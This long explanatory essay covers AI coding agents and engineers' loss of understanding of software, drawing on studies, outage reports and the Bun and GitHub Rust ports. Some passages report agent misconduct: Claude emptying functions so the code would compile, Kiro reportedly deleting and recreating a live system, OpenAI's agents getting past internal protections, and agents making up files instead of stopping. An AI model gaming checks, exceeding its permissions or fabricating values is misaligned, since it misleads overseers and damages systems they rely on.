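Structural engineers have also had more time to understand their systems. The first Sleipner base took about three years to design and build, and it didn't change overnight. The research on code-compliant structural design treats the engineer's pace as a bottleneck that LLMs could remove. Without that bottleneck, a firm could compare many more designs, but its engineers would have less time to understand the one they built.

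## What happens when a poorly understood system must be changed or repaired?

Teams change most software every week, while a bridge may stand unchanged for decades. Suppose the lamp shop decides to sell abroad and needs prices in several currencies. The engineer who had an agent build the wish list has left, and nobody else knows that the shop keeps a price history. The history records numbers without currencies, so when a lamp's price changes from 100 dollars to 90 euros, the nightly program will treat the change as a price drop and email everyone with the lamp on their wish list.

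### From one person to a team

A colleague who knew about the price history could have prevented those emails, but a team can cover its members' gaps only up to a point. If five engineers each understand a random half of a system's parts, the chance that nobody understands a given part is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If each understands only 30% of the parts, the chance rises to 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Each engineer knows two fifths less, but the team has over five times as many parts that nobody understands. Real teams do better if they divide the system between them, and worse if they all skip the same agent-written parts.

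Engineers also need to know which colleague to ask. LeadDev's *AI coding creates two kinds of debt. You're only measuring one* (2026) points out that juniors who get stuck now often ask AI instead of a senior. The AI may well answer faster and more patiently, but the senior doesn't learn what the junior was struggling with or get to pass on what they know. A junior at the lamp shop who asks the payments specialist about refunds might also hear about the week the shop refunded everyone twice. Nobody wrote that down, so an LLM can explain the refund code but can't tell the junior what happened that week.

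Storey's student team is the best-known example of this problem. Storey had encouraged students on a start-up course to use AI, and they quickly got products into users' hands but ran into trouble when they had to act on the users' feedback. By week seven or eight, one team could not make even simple changes without breaking something else. The students blamed messy code. Storey concluded that they had lost track of which features they were building and why, and of who on the team knew what. Storey told LeadDev that one student on one of the teams had supervised the AI that generated the code. The others could not work on the code, and even the student who had supervised the AI could not make a requested change.

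This is one teacher's account, and Storey accepts that the code may have been messy too. Inexperienced teams got stuck like this long before LLMs, and badly structured code also breaks in one place when someone changes another. Giving the program to an experienced engineer would have helped to show whether the main problem was the code or the students' lack of understanding. If the engineer had found it easy to change, the main problem was probably the students' lack of understanding.

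The software company Infobip surveyed 96 former interns to try to measure what juniors learn. Those who interned up to summer 2023 rated their growth in technical skill at 2.50 points on average, compared with 1.56 for those who started in winter 2024 or later. In one group from summer 2025, more than half of whom used AI heavily, the average was 0.69.

These figures are weak evidence that AI slowed the interns' learning. They are self-assessments, and the survey also asked about current skill, so earlier interns may have counted years of later work as growth. Ratings for teamwork fell almost as much as those for technical skill (from 2.51 to 1.69). That could mean that interns who ask AI get less practice working with colleagues, but we'd also expect it if the later interns had less time to improve.

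### Reasons that nobody recorded

In writing reviewed by Tavantzis and colleagues, practitioners describe similar problems in working teams. Some say engineers avoid parts of the system they no longer trust. Others say that knowledge becomes concentrated in a small group who handle all the difficult work, or that newcomers take longer to settle in because their colleagues can't explain why the code is the way it is. One writer warns that code reviewers can no longer safely assume that authors understand their own code.

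A common complaint is that the reasons for design decisions get lost. One writer argues that when a senior engineer leaves, some of their knowledge survives in notes, messages and colleagues' memories, while the knowledge in an AI session disappears when the session ends. This slightly overstates the loss, because a team can save the transcript, but the transcript will contain only the reasons that someone stated.

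Another writer claims that a repair that took ten minutes when someone understood the system can become a four-hour investigation when nobody does. The claim is plausible, but the figures are illustrative rather than measured.

The review can't be used to estimate how common these problems are. Tavantzis and colleagues deliberately left out how often each one came up. Of their 76 sources, 58 are articles by practitioners and 11 come from companies, including vendors. They searched for writing about lost understanding, so a team that had used agents for a year without trouble was unlikely to appear. Many of the pieces also respond to a blog post by Storey, who co-wrote the review, so they are not independent reports of the same problem.

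### Later work on AI-written code

Researchers have measured later work more carefully, but mostly by examining the code. *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment with people. In late 2024, 76 developers added a feature to a web application for finding recipes, 39 with AI assistants and 37 without. The researchers then randomly assigned these versions to new developers to extend without AI, and 75 of the new developers finished.

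The newcomers took a median of 136 minutes to extend the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend the rest. This difference could easily be due to chance, since extending AI-assisted code could plausibly be anywhere from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the finished code was about the same, at 8.49 and 8.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. AI-assisted code didn't seem harder to extend, although the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Two thirds of the newcomers never submitted a valid solution, and some may have given up because of the code they received.

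The newcomers had not written the code they received, so the experiment compares two kinds of unfamiliar code. It doesn't test whether people who use AI can still change their own code. The tic-tac-toe study comes closer to testing this because the students extended their own games. In that study, a better starting program roughly made up for weaker understanding.

Most AI assistants in the recipe experiment were also less autonomous than today's coding agents. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested whether code written by agents is harder to change than human code. They started from 1,377 tasks based on real projects, each with a description of the change to make and tests to check it. For each task, they removed the code inside the relevant functions and had an agent rewrite it. The agent's version had to pass the tests that the original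 human version passed, without already completing the task. An agent then attempted the task on both versions.

The researchers did this with four LLMs and four collections of tasks, for 16 comparisons. Agents solved fewer tasks on agent-written code in 12 of them, more in three and the same number in one. The largest drop was in GLM 4.7's success rate, which fell from 45.2% to 32.0%. Some of the other gaps come from very few tasks. For example, GPT-5's drop of 12.5 percentage points on one collection is a difference of two tasks out of 16. *Do AI Agents Write Less Maintainable Code Than Human Developers?*, an earlier abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, calls the effect consistent, but the full results don't quite support that.

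Standard measures of complexity did not explain the gap. The clearest difference between the human and agent code was how each handled unexpected input. Suppose the lamp shop has a function that looks up a price. If a lamp has no price, the human version stops with an error, while the agent's version returns an empty value. Both pass the existing tests. When someone later adds gift cards, the new code treats the empty value as zero and charges nothing for the lamp. When the agent's version had changed this kind of behaviour, the odds that later work would succeed only with the human version were 1.83 times as high as when it had not.

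The comparison may favour human code, because the tests for the follow-up tasks came from the original projects. An agent's version could fail by breaking an expectation the developers never stated. Real projects also contain such expectations, so this is a practical problem as well as a possible bias. But the experiment doesn't show whether people would have struggled in the same way, and newer agents may handle the follow-up tasks better.

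Two other studies followed real projects before and after they adopted AI tools. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) examined 806 public projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. It compared how these projects and 1,380 similar projects that had not adopted Cursor changed over the same months. This comparison removes trends that affect all projects, but not changes that coincide with adoption, such as a team starting a big new feature.

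Projects that adopted Cursor added several times as much code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from an automatic code checker rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 42%, and both stayed higher. Much of this increase came from having more code. Among projects that grew in similar ways, Cursor was associated with a 9% rise in complexity and no clear rise in warnings.

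Projects whose code became more complex tended to add less code afterwards. This is consistent with hard-to-follow code slowing developers down, but He and colleagues did not test what the developers understood. They also could not see how much each project used Cursor after adopting it, so some of the slowdown may have come from developers using it less.

*Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (Larsen and Moghaddam, 2026) used a similar method on 151 Java projects, 74 of which had adopted coding agents. The researchers followed each project for six months before and after adoption and counted architectural smells, such as packages that depend on each other in a circle. The adopters' code grew by 12.8% compared with the other projects, but the number of smells rose by 1.1%, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change.

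The number of smells per thousand lines fell by 6.7%, but this rate can fall without any repairs if the code grows. If a project with 100 smells grows from 50,000 to 56,000 lines and still has 100 smells, the rate falls by 11%. The data are compatible with anything from an 8% fall to an 11% rise in the number of smells. The structure of these established projects was also in place before they adopted agents, and six months may be too short for structural problems to appear.

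| Study | What it measured | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Borg and colleagues | Time people took to extend unfamiliar code | 136 minutes, compared with 173 without AI (no clear difference) |
| Patel and colleagues | Follow-up tasks solved by agents | Fewer in 12 of 16 comparisons |
| He and colleagues | Warnings and complexity | Up 30% and 42% |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | Number of architectural smells | Up 1.1% (no clear change) |

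The two studies of real projects can both be right, because a function can become more tangled without creating a new connection between packages. All four studies are mainly about code quality. Only the recipe experiment had people do the later work, and it measured their speed and results rather than their understanding.

An average for AI-written code can also hide large differences between tools. Kraishan found that AI agents differed more from one another than from human programmers on several measures of code quality and later maintenance.

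According to research cited in *Who Finishes the Job?*, people and tools modify code written by AI agents less often than code written by humans, but a larger share of the modifications are corrections. Agents' code may need fewer changes, or engineers may avoid changing it until it breaks because they don't understand it. Either would reduce the number of modifications, so that number alone can't distinguish between them.

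### Repair under pressure

An engineer adding currencies to the lamp shop can spend a day reading the code first. But when the checkout fails, the shop loses money every minute, and whoever is on call has to use what they already know to find the fault.

Some engineers want agents to take over most of this work. *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (Hochstein, 2026) describes a proposal by Boris Tane, who has started a company based on it. Agents would respond to every alarm first, collect the evidence, repair what they can and call a person only when the problem is new to them. This would let engineers sleep, and an agent that has read the whole codebase may have more information about the checkout than the engineer on call.

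Agents may not always recognise when they need help. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, describes AI as superhuman at reading logs (the records a system keeps of its own activity) but weak at telling causes from coincidences. Suppose a full disk makes the shop's orders and emails fail in the same minute. An agent might blame the mail company and switch to another, which would leave the disk full and add a second problem.

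Engineers would also get less practice, as Bainbridge argued about plant operators. If the lamp shop has 50 incidents a year and five engineers share them equally, each handles ten. If an agent resolves 45, each engineer handles one, and it is probably among the hardest. How much learning they lose depends on which incidents the agent takes over. An engineer learns very little from restarting the same server for the twentieth time, but tracing a duplicate email back to the nightly program is a way to learn how several parts of the shop fit together.

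Hochstein expects the worst incidents to happen when agents try to repair a system and damage it further before anyone steps in. By the time an engineer joins, the agent may have restarted the database, changed the retry settings and deleted a queue of unsent emails. The engineer has to understand the original fault, the three repairs and how they affected one another, perhaps while the agent is still making changes. Agents can also behave in ways that no colleague would. Hochstein's example is a security incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to get past internal protections.

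The claim that AI agents will make incidents worse before asking for help is a forecast, and people do this too. A complete log of an agent's actions might be easier to follow than a tired engineer's memory of the last hour, but working out why each repair failed would still require someone who knows the system.

### Outages and their published causes

*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes an industry report suggesting that four in five organisations have had outages as a result of AI code. An organisation that uses both AI and human code will probably have had outages from both, so this figure doesn't show that AI code fails more often. It also doesn't show whether the engineers understood the code. Published accounts of particular outages give more detail, though companies have reasons to protect their reputations.

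The most disputed case is an outage in December 2025 at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business. According to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers let Amazon's coding tool Kiro make changes by itself, which caused a 13-hour outage. The tool reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody had to review its changes. The newspaper also reported at least one other outage involving an AI tool.

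Amazon blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It said the outage affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customers contacted it about it. It called the report of a second AWS outage entirely false. Afterwards, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems.

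Both accounts point to overly broad permissions, and they differ mainly on whether the AI was to blame. In its statement, Amazon doesn't say whether Kiro deleted anything. Neither account shows that engineers had lost their understanding of Cost Explorer, and an engineer who knew the service well could still give a tool too much access to it.

Amazon traced a much larger AWS outage in October 2025 to a different cause, a timing fault in ordinary automation that managed the internet addresses of its services (Hall, 2026, *AI code quality*). The automation erased the address of a database service that many other services relied on. In its published explanation, Amazon does not blame AI-written code.

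*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a single week in March 2026. A briefing note for an internal meeting, reported by the Financial Times and quoted in Tom's Hardware's *In wake of outage, Amazon calls upon senior engineers to address issues*, linked recent incidents to "Gen-AI assisted changes". Amazon replied that none of the incidents it reviewed had involved AI-written code and only one had involved AI tools. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon said its systems had let the engineer's mistake spread further than it should have.

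This incident is more relevant to understanding, because an engineer who knew that part of the system well might have realised the advice was wrong. But Amazon hasn't said what the engineer knew, and someone who read the old wiki directly could have made the same mistake. The outdated wiki is also an example of what Storey calls intent debt, and the AI tool repeated the wiki's error to an engineer who may not have seen how old the page was.

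AI played a less direct part in some outages in November 2026. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked outages at several banks and in an internal National Security Agency system to badly implemented security patches. AI had found flaws, and technical teams were rushing to repair them before attackers could use them. One security specialist said there wasn't always time to test every update fully. The head of an AI company said that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems it affects.

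That last comment describes a lack of understanding, but it comes from an outsider, not an investigation. The pressure is easier to document. Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors patching flaws exposed by one AI model. Even engineers who understood their systems well could break something at that pace.

Microsoft's email and messaging services also failed that month, and the company said AI agents were not involved. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that Microsoft had shipped a repair in July that contained a fault. The fault made servers lock up under a particular kind of load, and the repair had been in use around the world for more than three months before that load occurred.

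## Must anyone understand the inside of a system that passes its tests?

Microsoft's faulty repair ran for more than three months before the fault mattered. Plenty of software contains faults that never matter, and some engineers conclude that a team can do without understanding the inside of a system if it behaves well and passes good tests. (A test is a small program that runs part of the system and checks the result, such as whether a 10% discount on a $50 lamp gives $45.)

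An engineer at the lamp shop might defend not knowing about the nightly program like this. Nobody at the shop can explain how the database works inside, yet they use it every day. The wish list is a small part of the shop, and anyone can see from the outside whether it works. An agent can read the code and explain it in a minute if somebody needs to know more, or rewrite it by the afternoon if it turns out to be bad. Learning it now would take hours that the engineer could spend on gift cards.

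For a wish list, that may well be right. Each part of the argument has problems in larger systems, though.

### The compiler analogy

Few programmers now read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code. On one view, a prompt is the next step up from code, so programmers can also stop reading the code that an AI tool produces from it.

But a compiler has a much narrower job than an agent. The programming language defines what each line means, so if the shop's code says to multiply the price by the quantity, every correct compiler must produce instructions that do so. The compiler can affect how fast the program runs, but a programmer who knows the language can predict what the program will compute without looking inside the compiler. A request to email customers when a price drops isn't defined that precisely. One agent might compare prices every night and another might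 send the email at once, and both would have done what the engineer asked.

Compilers have bugs too. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah reported more than 325 previously unknown ones, which they found by feeding randomly generated programs to C compilers. Programmers still have good reason to trust a compiler, because it has so many users that somebody else usually hits a bug first, and its developers understand it well enough to repair it. The lamp shop has less reason to trust its nightly program, which has only one user and which perhaps nobody understands.

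A defender of the analogy could answer that engineers should write better requests. Specifying the mail company and when to send the emails would leave the agent less to choose. But the engineer has to know that these are choices, and a request that settled all of them would be about as long and exact as the code. One participant in the focus group run by van Heesch and colleagues compared AI to an outsourcing firm instead. This fits better, since clients also leave many choices to a contractor, but someone at the firm usually knows what it chose.

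The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain has used the term "intellectual debt" since 2019 for what people take on when they know that something works but not why. One of his examples is aspirin, which doctors prescribed for decades before anyone could explain how it relieves pain. The debt was worth taking on, because patients would have been worse off waiting for the explanation. Zittrain was more worried about what happens when many systems that nobody can explain start to affect one another.

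### Judging a part from the outside

In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon let programs set their prices for the same textbook about flies. One program set its price at 0.998 times the other's, to be slightly cheaper. The other set its price at 1.27 times the first one's, perhaps because that seller had no copy and would have had to buy one. Either program would have passed a test on its own, but together they raised the price by about 27% every round, and it exceeded $23 million before a seller corrected it.

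Engineers usually try to prevent such surprises by containing each part. *Most of Your Architecture Was Just Expensive Code* (2026), a Phoenix Architecture essay in favour of making code disposable, draws on David Parnas's 1972 argument that each part of a program should hide the decisions most likely to change. People can then understand one part while knowing less about the rest. The lamp shop, for example, needs to know what to send the mail company and what comes back, but not how the mail company's servers work. If the wish list is equally well contained, its code can be a mess without harming the checkout.

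It is hard to know whether a fault in one part will stay there. The wish list looked like a separate feature until the shop added currencies and the price history started to produce false price drops. To say how far a fault could spread, an engineer has to know what the part is connected to, which means knowing something about the inside of the system.

Agents can also remove a boundary without anyone intending it. In an example from The Phoenix Architecture, a team has decided that the payments code may change accounts only through an approved route. An agent repairing a fault in refunds writes to the accounts directly because that is simpler. The tests pass and the code gets shorter, but the payments code can now bypass the route the team required. A change like that might once have taken six months of work across dozens of services, so nobody made it casually, but an agent can make it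 in seconds.

A team can write an automatic rule that rejects any change of this kind, so the agent has to find another approach. This is a good reply, because it would let engineers learn the boundaries and ignore much of what lies between them. But it works best for simple rules about which parts of the system may use which others. It is harder to check automatically that clicking "refund" twice pays the customer only once, and there is no reliable automatic check for whether a change makes later ones harder.

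The rules also have to stay current. The Phoenix Architecture cites an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents tended to follow a written standard even where the existing code was better. An outdated standard could therefore do more harm than no standard.

### Explanations on request

An LLM can read all of the lamp shop's code faster than any engineer and answer questions about it at any hour. If its answers are good, perhaps nobody needs to remember how the nightly program works, just as most people no longer remember phone numbers.

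A wrong explanation of a program is harder to spot than a wrong phone number, because it can sound as good as a correct one. This is especially true of explanations of design choices, since the code rarely contains the reasons for them. If a new engineer asks why the shop uses a relational database, an LLM might give the plausible answer that it copes better with heavy traffic, when the team chose it because faulty orders cost money. In the experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues, agents that lacked a fact they needed often guessed a value or made up a file instead of stopping.

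Engineers can check an agent's claims about what a program does by running it. If the agent says the nightly program gives up after three attempts, they can disconnect it from the mail company and count the attempts. But they can't test a claim about why the team built it that way.

A correct explanation can also leave people feeling that they understand more than they do. In 2002, the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. People lowered their ratings after trying to write out how the devices worked. Similarly, an engineer who reads a clear account of the nightly program may feel sure they understand it, but be unable to say what happens if the server restarts after half the emails have gone out.

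Rozenblit and Keil did not study AI. Explanations can also teach people, and may have taught the three people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who asked for code and an explanation together.

Engineers also can't ask about a nightly program they've never heard of, although they could ask for a list of everything that runs at night. Better tools might show this information unprompted, but engineers would still have to read it and recognise which items matter.

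### Half a million lines in eleven days

If a team can rewrite a program with little effort, badly understood code matters less, because the team can replace it instead of untangling it. For decades, the standard advice was never to rewrite a program from scratch. In 2000, the programmer Joel Spolsky called doing so the worst strategic mistake a software company can make. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) recalls his warning, then argues that AI has changed the economics of rewriting. The two best-documented examples from 2026 are both ports, meaning translations of an existing program into another programming language.

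| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Old code | 535,496 lines of Zig | TypeScript |
| New code | About 780,000 lines of Rust | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of the AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Method | All at once | In stages, over 128 pull requests |

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, for example on a web server. Its developers kept having to fix memory mistakes, such as using a piece of memory after giving it back. Rust's compiler rejects most code with such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator Jarred Sumner, describes in detail how an LLM ported Bun to Rust. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to do this by hand. He has an interest in the port's success because Anthropic owns Bun and makes the LLM.

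Sceptics had underestimated how fast engineers could convert code with AI. The blog post *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer* responded to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of one engineer converting a million lines of code in a month. The post called it dangerously naive to suggest that a few engineers with AI could modernise a system of several million lines in months. Bun is smaller than that, but one engineer oversaw its port at a rate of about 1.5 million lines a month.

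### What the engineers relied on

Sumner began the rewrite of Bun with about three hours of discussion, which Claude turned into a guide for translating each common pattern from Zig into Rust. Claude also worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448 files. For each copy that wrote code, two others checked the code for faults without seeing the writer's reasoning. Claude then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. At one point it got code to compile by emptying the functions that contained errors, and Sumner had to change its instructions.

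The main safeguard was Bun's own tests. On one version of Linux, more than 60,000 tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks. The team had written them in TypeScript rather than Zig, so the same tests could run on both the old program and the new one. Sumner merged the port only after every test passed on every platform, and he made sure that Claude had not skipped any.

Sumner also knew the program, having written the first version alone in a year. The port kept Bun's architecture and stayed as close to the old code as possible so that the team could still maintain it. Sumner read a lot of it side by side with the original and writes that anyone who understands the Zig version understands the Rust one. The port is therefore good evidence that engineers don't have to write or read every line of a translation, but much weaker evidence that they can do without understanding the program,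 because the team already understood the old version.

Despite all those tests, the port introduced 19 known faults. One came from a line that both checked something and added a file to a list. In Zig that line always ran, but the Rust equivalent ran only in the developers' version, so the version users received never added the file. In another case, Claude left a placeholder value of 64 where the original value was 2,048. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which was too few for some real projects but evidently enough for every test.

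The team has fixed all 19, and the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one, so users are probably better off. But the engineers could trace these faults by comparing two programs that were supposed to do the same thing, and a team that had asked an agent for a new program would have had no older version to compare it with.

GitHub was more gradual in replacing the Copilot runtime, the software that runs sessions with its coding agent. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports that the team replaced it in stages while continuing to release new versions, with automated tests and human review. In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), Stephen Toub, who led the port, describes it as a rewrite that nobody would have had the resources for before agents. Copilot's command-line tool was running on the new code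 by late August, according to GitHub (2026).

GitHub's publicity credited one engineer and a team of agents, but Jovanović (2026) points out in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that teammates also reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages. He adds that no human read all 800,000 lines. At an assumed pace of 400 lines an hour, which is not especially slow, reading them would take 2,000 hours, or about a working year. GitHub's engineers relied instead on tests and selective review, and they too had a working program to copy.

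### From porting to disposable code

Some engineers want to go further than porting. They would keep the tests and documents, treat the code as disposable, and have an agent write a new version whenever the old one became awkward. Brian Lee objects in *What's in a codebase?* (2026) that the code is the most faithful specification a product has, because it is what users and engineers deal with every day.

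Suppose the lamp shop's customers rely on 200 details that no test or document covers, such as the order in which lamps appear in search results. If a rewrite has a 98% chance of preserving each detail, it will break four on average. A shop that rewrote its code every week would average four unexpected breakages a week. A line-by-line translation avoids most of these breakages because it copies the undocumented details too.

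The team also learns from each surprise and can write a test so that the next version keeps that detail. The Phoenix Architecture recommends asking of any feature whether you would care if a new version changed it and, if so, writing it down while you still remember why. But the essay accepts that this only works for people who understand the system. An engineer who doesn't know about the shop's promise to delete old addresses after two years has no reason to write a test for it.

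An agent that writes the tests as well as the code can also make the same mistake in both. If it wrongly assumes that refunds include the delivery charge, it will write that assumption into the test too, and the incorrect code will pass.

Deleting code doesn't undo its effects. The shop can delete the nightly program, but it can't take back the emails, and its price history will still lack currencies. The essay also reports that Dex Horthy of the company HumanLayer tried to develop software almost without human involvement. After several serious failures, the team reportedly found it easier to rebuild parts by hand than to recover from what the agents had produced. That account is second-hand, and newer agents might have done better.

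### What a formal proof adds

A test checks one case at a time, while a mathematical proof can cover every case at once. Engineers call this formal verification. They write down a property the program must have, called a specification, and prove that the code always satisfies it. For the lamp shop, one specification might be that the refunds on an order never add up to more than the customer paid:

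**r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ p**

Here p is the payment and each r is a refund. Even with a single refund, payments and refunds of up to $1,000 in whole cents give about 10 billion combinations, and a team might test a few dozen. Suppose the code approves a refund only if it is no larger than p minus the total already refunded. That total starts at zero, and no approved refund can push it above p. The rule therefore holds after any number of refunds.

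A proof-checking program can confirm each step of such an argument. Engineers who trust the checker then don't have to trust the agent that wrote the code or the proof, or know how either works. Tests can't provide this assurance, and proof checking is the best available answer to the worry that nobody has read the code.

It only covers the rules somebody wrote, though. A shop that never refunds anyone satisfies the rule, and so does one that sends every refund to the wrong card. The engineers can add rules to exclude both, but they have to think of those rules and judge whether the full set describes what the shop should do.

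A proof also rests on assumptions, and even if its logic is correct, its conclusion may be false when they don't hold. This one assumes that the shop handles one refund at a time. If a customer who paid $100 has two requests for $60 running at the same moment, the code may check both before it records either. Each check finds no earlier refund, so the code approves both and pays out $120.

Real cases show both the benefit and the limits of guarantees about software. Yang and colleagues tested several compilers, including CompCert, whose developers had proved that its main stages preserve the meaning of a program. They found translation faults in every other compiler but none in those stages, though they did find some in parts of CompCert that the proof didn't cover. Rust's compiler gives a narrower guarantee, mostly about memory. Botmonster Tech's *Big Rust rewrites of 2026* (2026) reports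 that Ubuntu's new Rust tools drew 44 security advisories, none of them about memory bugs, so the guarantee seems to have worked but didn't cover those 44 problems.

Supporters of formal verification can reply that a specification is often much shorter than the code. Ten pages of rules are easier to understand than half a million lines of code, and AI can help by drafting the rules and pointing out flaws, such as a rule that would allow a shop never to give refunds. If they are right, engineers could safely understand much less of the code than they do now, but they would have to understand the rules.

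### Did anyone ever understand the whole system?

No one understood all of a large system before AI either. The Phoenix Architecture points out that senior engineers relied on a picture of the main parts and the boundaries between them, and on knowledge spread across many colleagues, rather than memorising every line of code. It would be unfair to demand more of a team that uses agents.

That is a good reason not to insist that somebody read every line. But when people wrote all the code, at least one person had once understood each part, more or less, while nobody may ever have understood a part written by an agent. Many companies already run old systems whose developers left years ago, and defenders can point to these as a precedent. It isn't an encouraging one, because the essay on Microsoft's goal describes such systems as the main headache of many board members in government and finance.

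The other general reply is that models keep improving. The Phoenix Architecture describes a continuing disagreement over whether capable enough models will cope with any code, however tangled, or will need clear names and boundaries as much as people do. Better models will presumably make fewer mistakes and give better explanations. They might also detect when a request leaves something open and prompt the engineer for the missing detail. That would overcome much of the objection to the compiler analogy, but the engineer would still have to give a sensible answer.

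### What evidence could settle

Several of these disagreements are about facts. Researchers could test whether explanations on request can replace knowledge by planting the same fault in a system for two groups to repair, one that has worked on the system for a year and one that has only an AI to explain it. If the second group repaired the fault as fast as the first and caused no new ones, the case for understanding in advance would be much weaker. The experiment would be worth repeating with each generation of models.

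Researchers could also have engineers direct agents in porting systems that have poor tests and that the engineers have never seen, then count the faults. We can't predict the result from the Bun and GitHub cases. To measure containment, companies could record how often a failure in one agent-written part starts in another.

Other disagreements would remain even if the AI did better in every comparison. Passing customers' addresses to a mail company might be safe, legal and convenient, and the shop might still not want to do it. The owner has to decide whether customers should have a say and how much risk to accept on their behalf, and can't settle either question by measuring the code. The owner can only make these decisions if someone at the shop knows that the mail company gets the addresses.

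## Which practices preserve understanding and oversight?

Engineers have proposed dozens of ways to make sure that someone in an organization understands how its systems work, but researchers have tested very few of them. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) notes that no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

The practice with the best evidence is making people think before they see or use an AI's answer, although that evidence comes from short online tasks and student exercises. The evidence for working in small pieces is only correlational. Practitioners also recommend written records, reviewer rotation, audits and regular work without AI. The arguments for these are often good, but nobody has shown that any of them preserves engineers' understanding.

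### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Suppose the engineer had sketched a design for the wish list before asking the agent for one. If the sketch had called for sending emails as soon as someone lowered a price, the nightly program in the agent's plan would have stood out. Psychologists call a step like sketching first a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think when they might otherwise just accept an answer. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, may have to name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

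In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photos of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut the carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and explained its choice, but its suggestions were wrong a quarter of the time. Some participants saw the suggestion at once. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it.

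| | Suggestion shown at once | Forcing step | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing steps helped people resist bad advice, but almost half still followed it. People without AI did far better on the same questions. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people who had to think first probably made slightly less use of good advice. Deciding first had no detectable advantage over waiting 30 seconds.

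The participants were online workers earning $2.50, and the experiment measured their choices, not what they understood afterwards. Sketching a design might teach an engineer more, because it takes longer and the engineer has to maintain the system, but this is untested.

*Epistemological Debt* (2026) proposes a stricter version, in which maintainers work out and defend a change by hand before they may use AI on that part of the system. This could take days in a large system. People can also complete a required step without thinking about it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text into a required box, and that an extra step may leave less time for the riskiest changes if the deadline stays the same. A sketch could also lead engineers to favor their own first idea over a better one from the agent.

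### Asking for smaller pieces

A reviewer will probably ask what a table of past prices is for if it is the only change, but could easily overlook it in a pull request that changes eleven files. One programmer in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues therefore never generates more code than they can review in one sitting. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, relays a suggestion from Mario Zechner, the creator of a coding agent, to limit how much code is generated each day. An engineer who reviews 400 lines an hour and has two hours a day for review would have to stop the agent after 800 lines.

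The evidence that working in small pieces preserves understanding is weak. In the tic-tac-toe study, the students who accepted changes one file at a time understood more, but they had also known more beforehand. Nobody tested the understanding of the chip designers who kept their requests small.

Splitting work into small pieces also means more waiting and more approvals, and reviewers who approve changes all day may stop reading them. Even careful reviewers can miss problems in how the pieces fit together. For example, if the price history, the nightly program and the retry rule each go to a different reviewer, all three may be approved without anyone realising that customers can now get the same email twice. Someone still has to look at the whole feature, preferably before the agent writes it. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) reports that developers who build coding agents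 suggested such early checks of what a change is meant to do.

### Explaining a change before merging it

Some teams want engineers to explain AI-written code before they merge it. One practitioner cited by Tavantzis and colleagues expects the engineer to explain how the code behaves in the normal case, how it can fail and why it takes that approach. Another describes an agent that quizzes developers and blocks the change until they can explain it. People often discover gaps in their understanding when they try to explain something, as they did when asked how zips and flush toilets work.

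*Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (Kazemitabaar, Huang et al., 2024) tested several versions of this idea on 82 programming students. The students, divided into eight groups, did four exercises with AI help and then wrote similar programs without it. Those who were only given the AI's code and an explanation averaged 32 points on the later programs. In the most successful group, students had to say what should happen at each step before the AI showed them the line of code. That group averaged 58 points but spent about 50% longer on the exercises.

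The difference could still be due to chance, because the groups had only 10 or 11 students each and the researchers compared seven techniques. In a second experiment, with 42 students, an improved version of the technique gave students a more accurate idea of what they could write without AI. A similarly accurate idea of what they understand would at least help engineers know when to ask for help.

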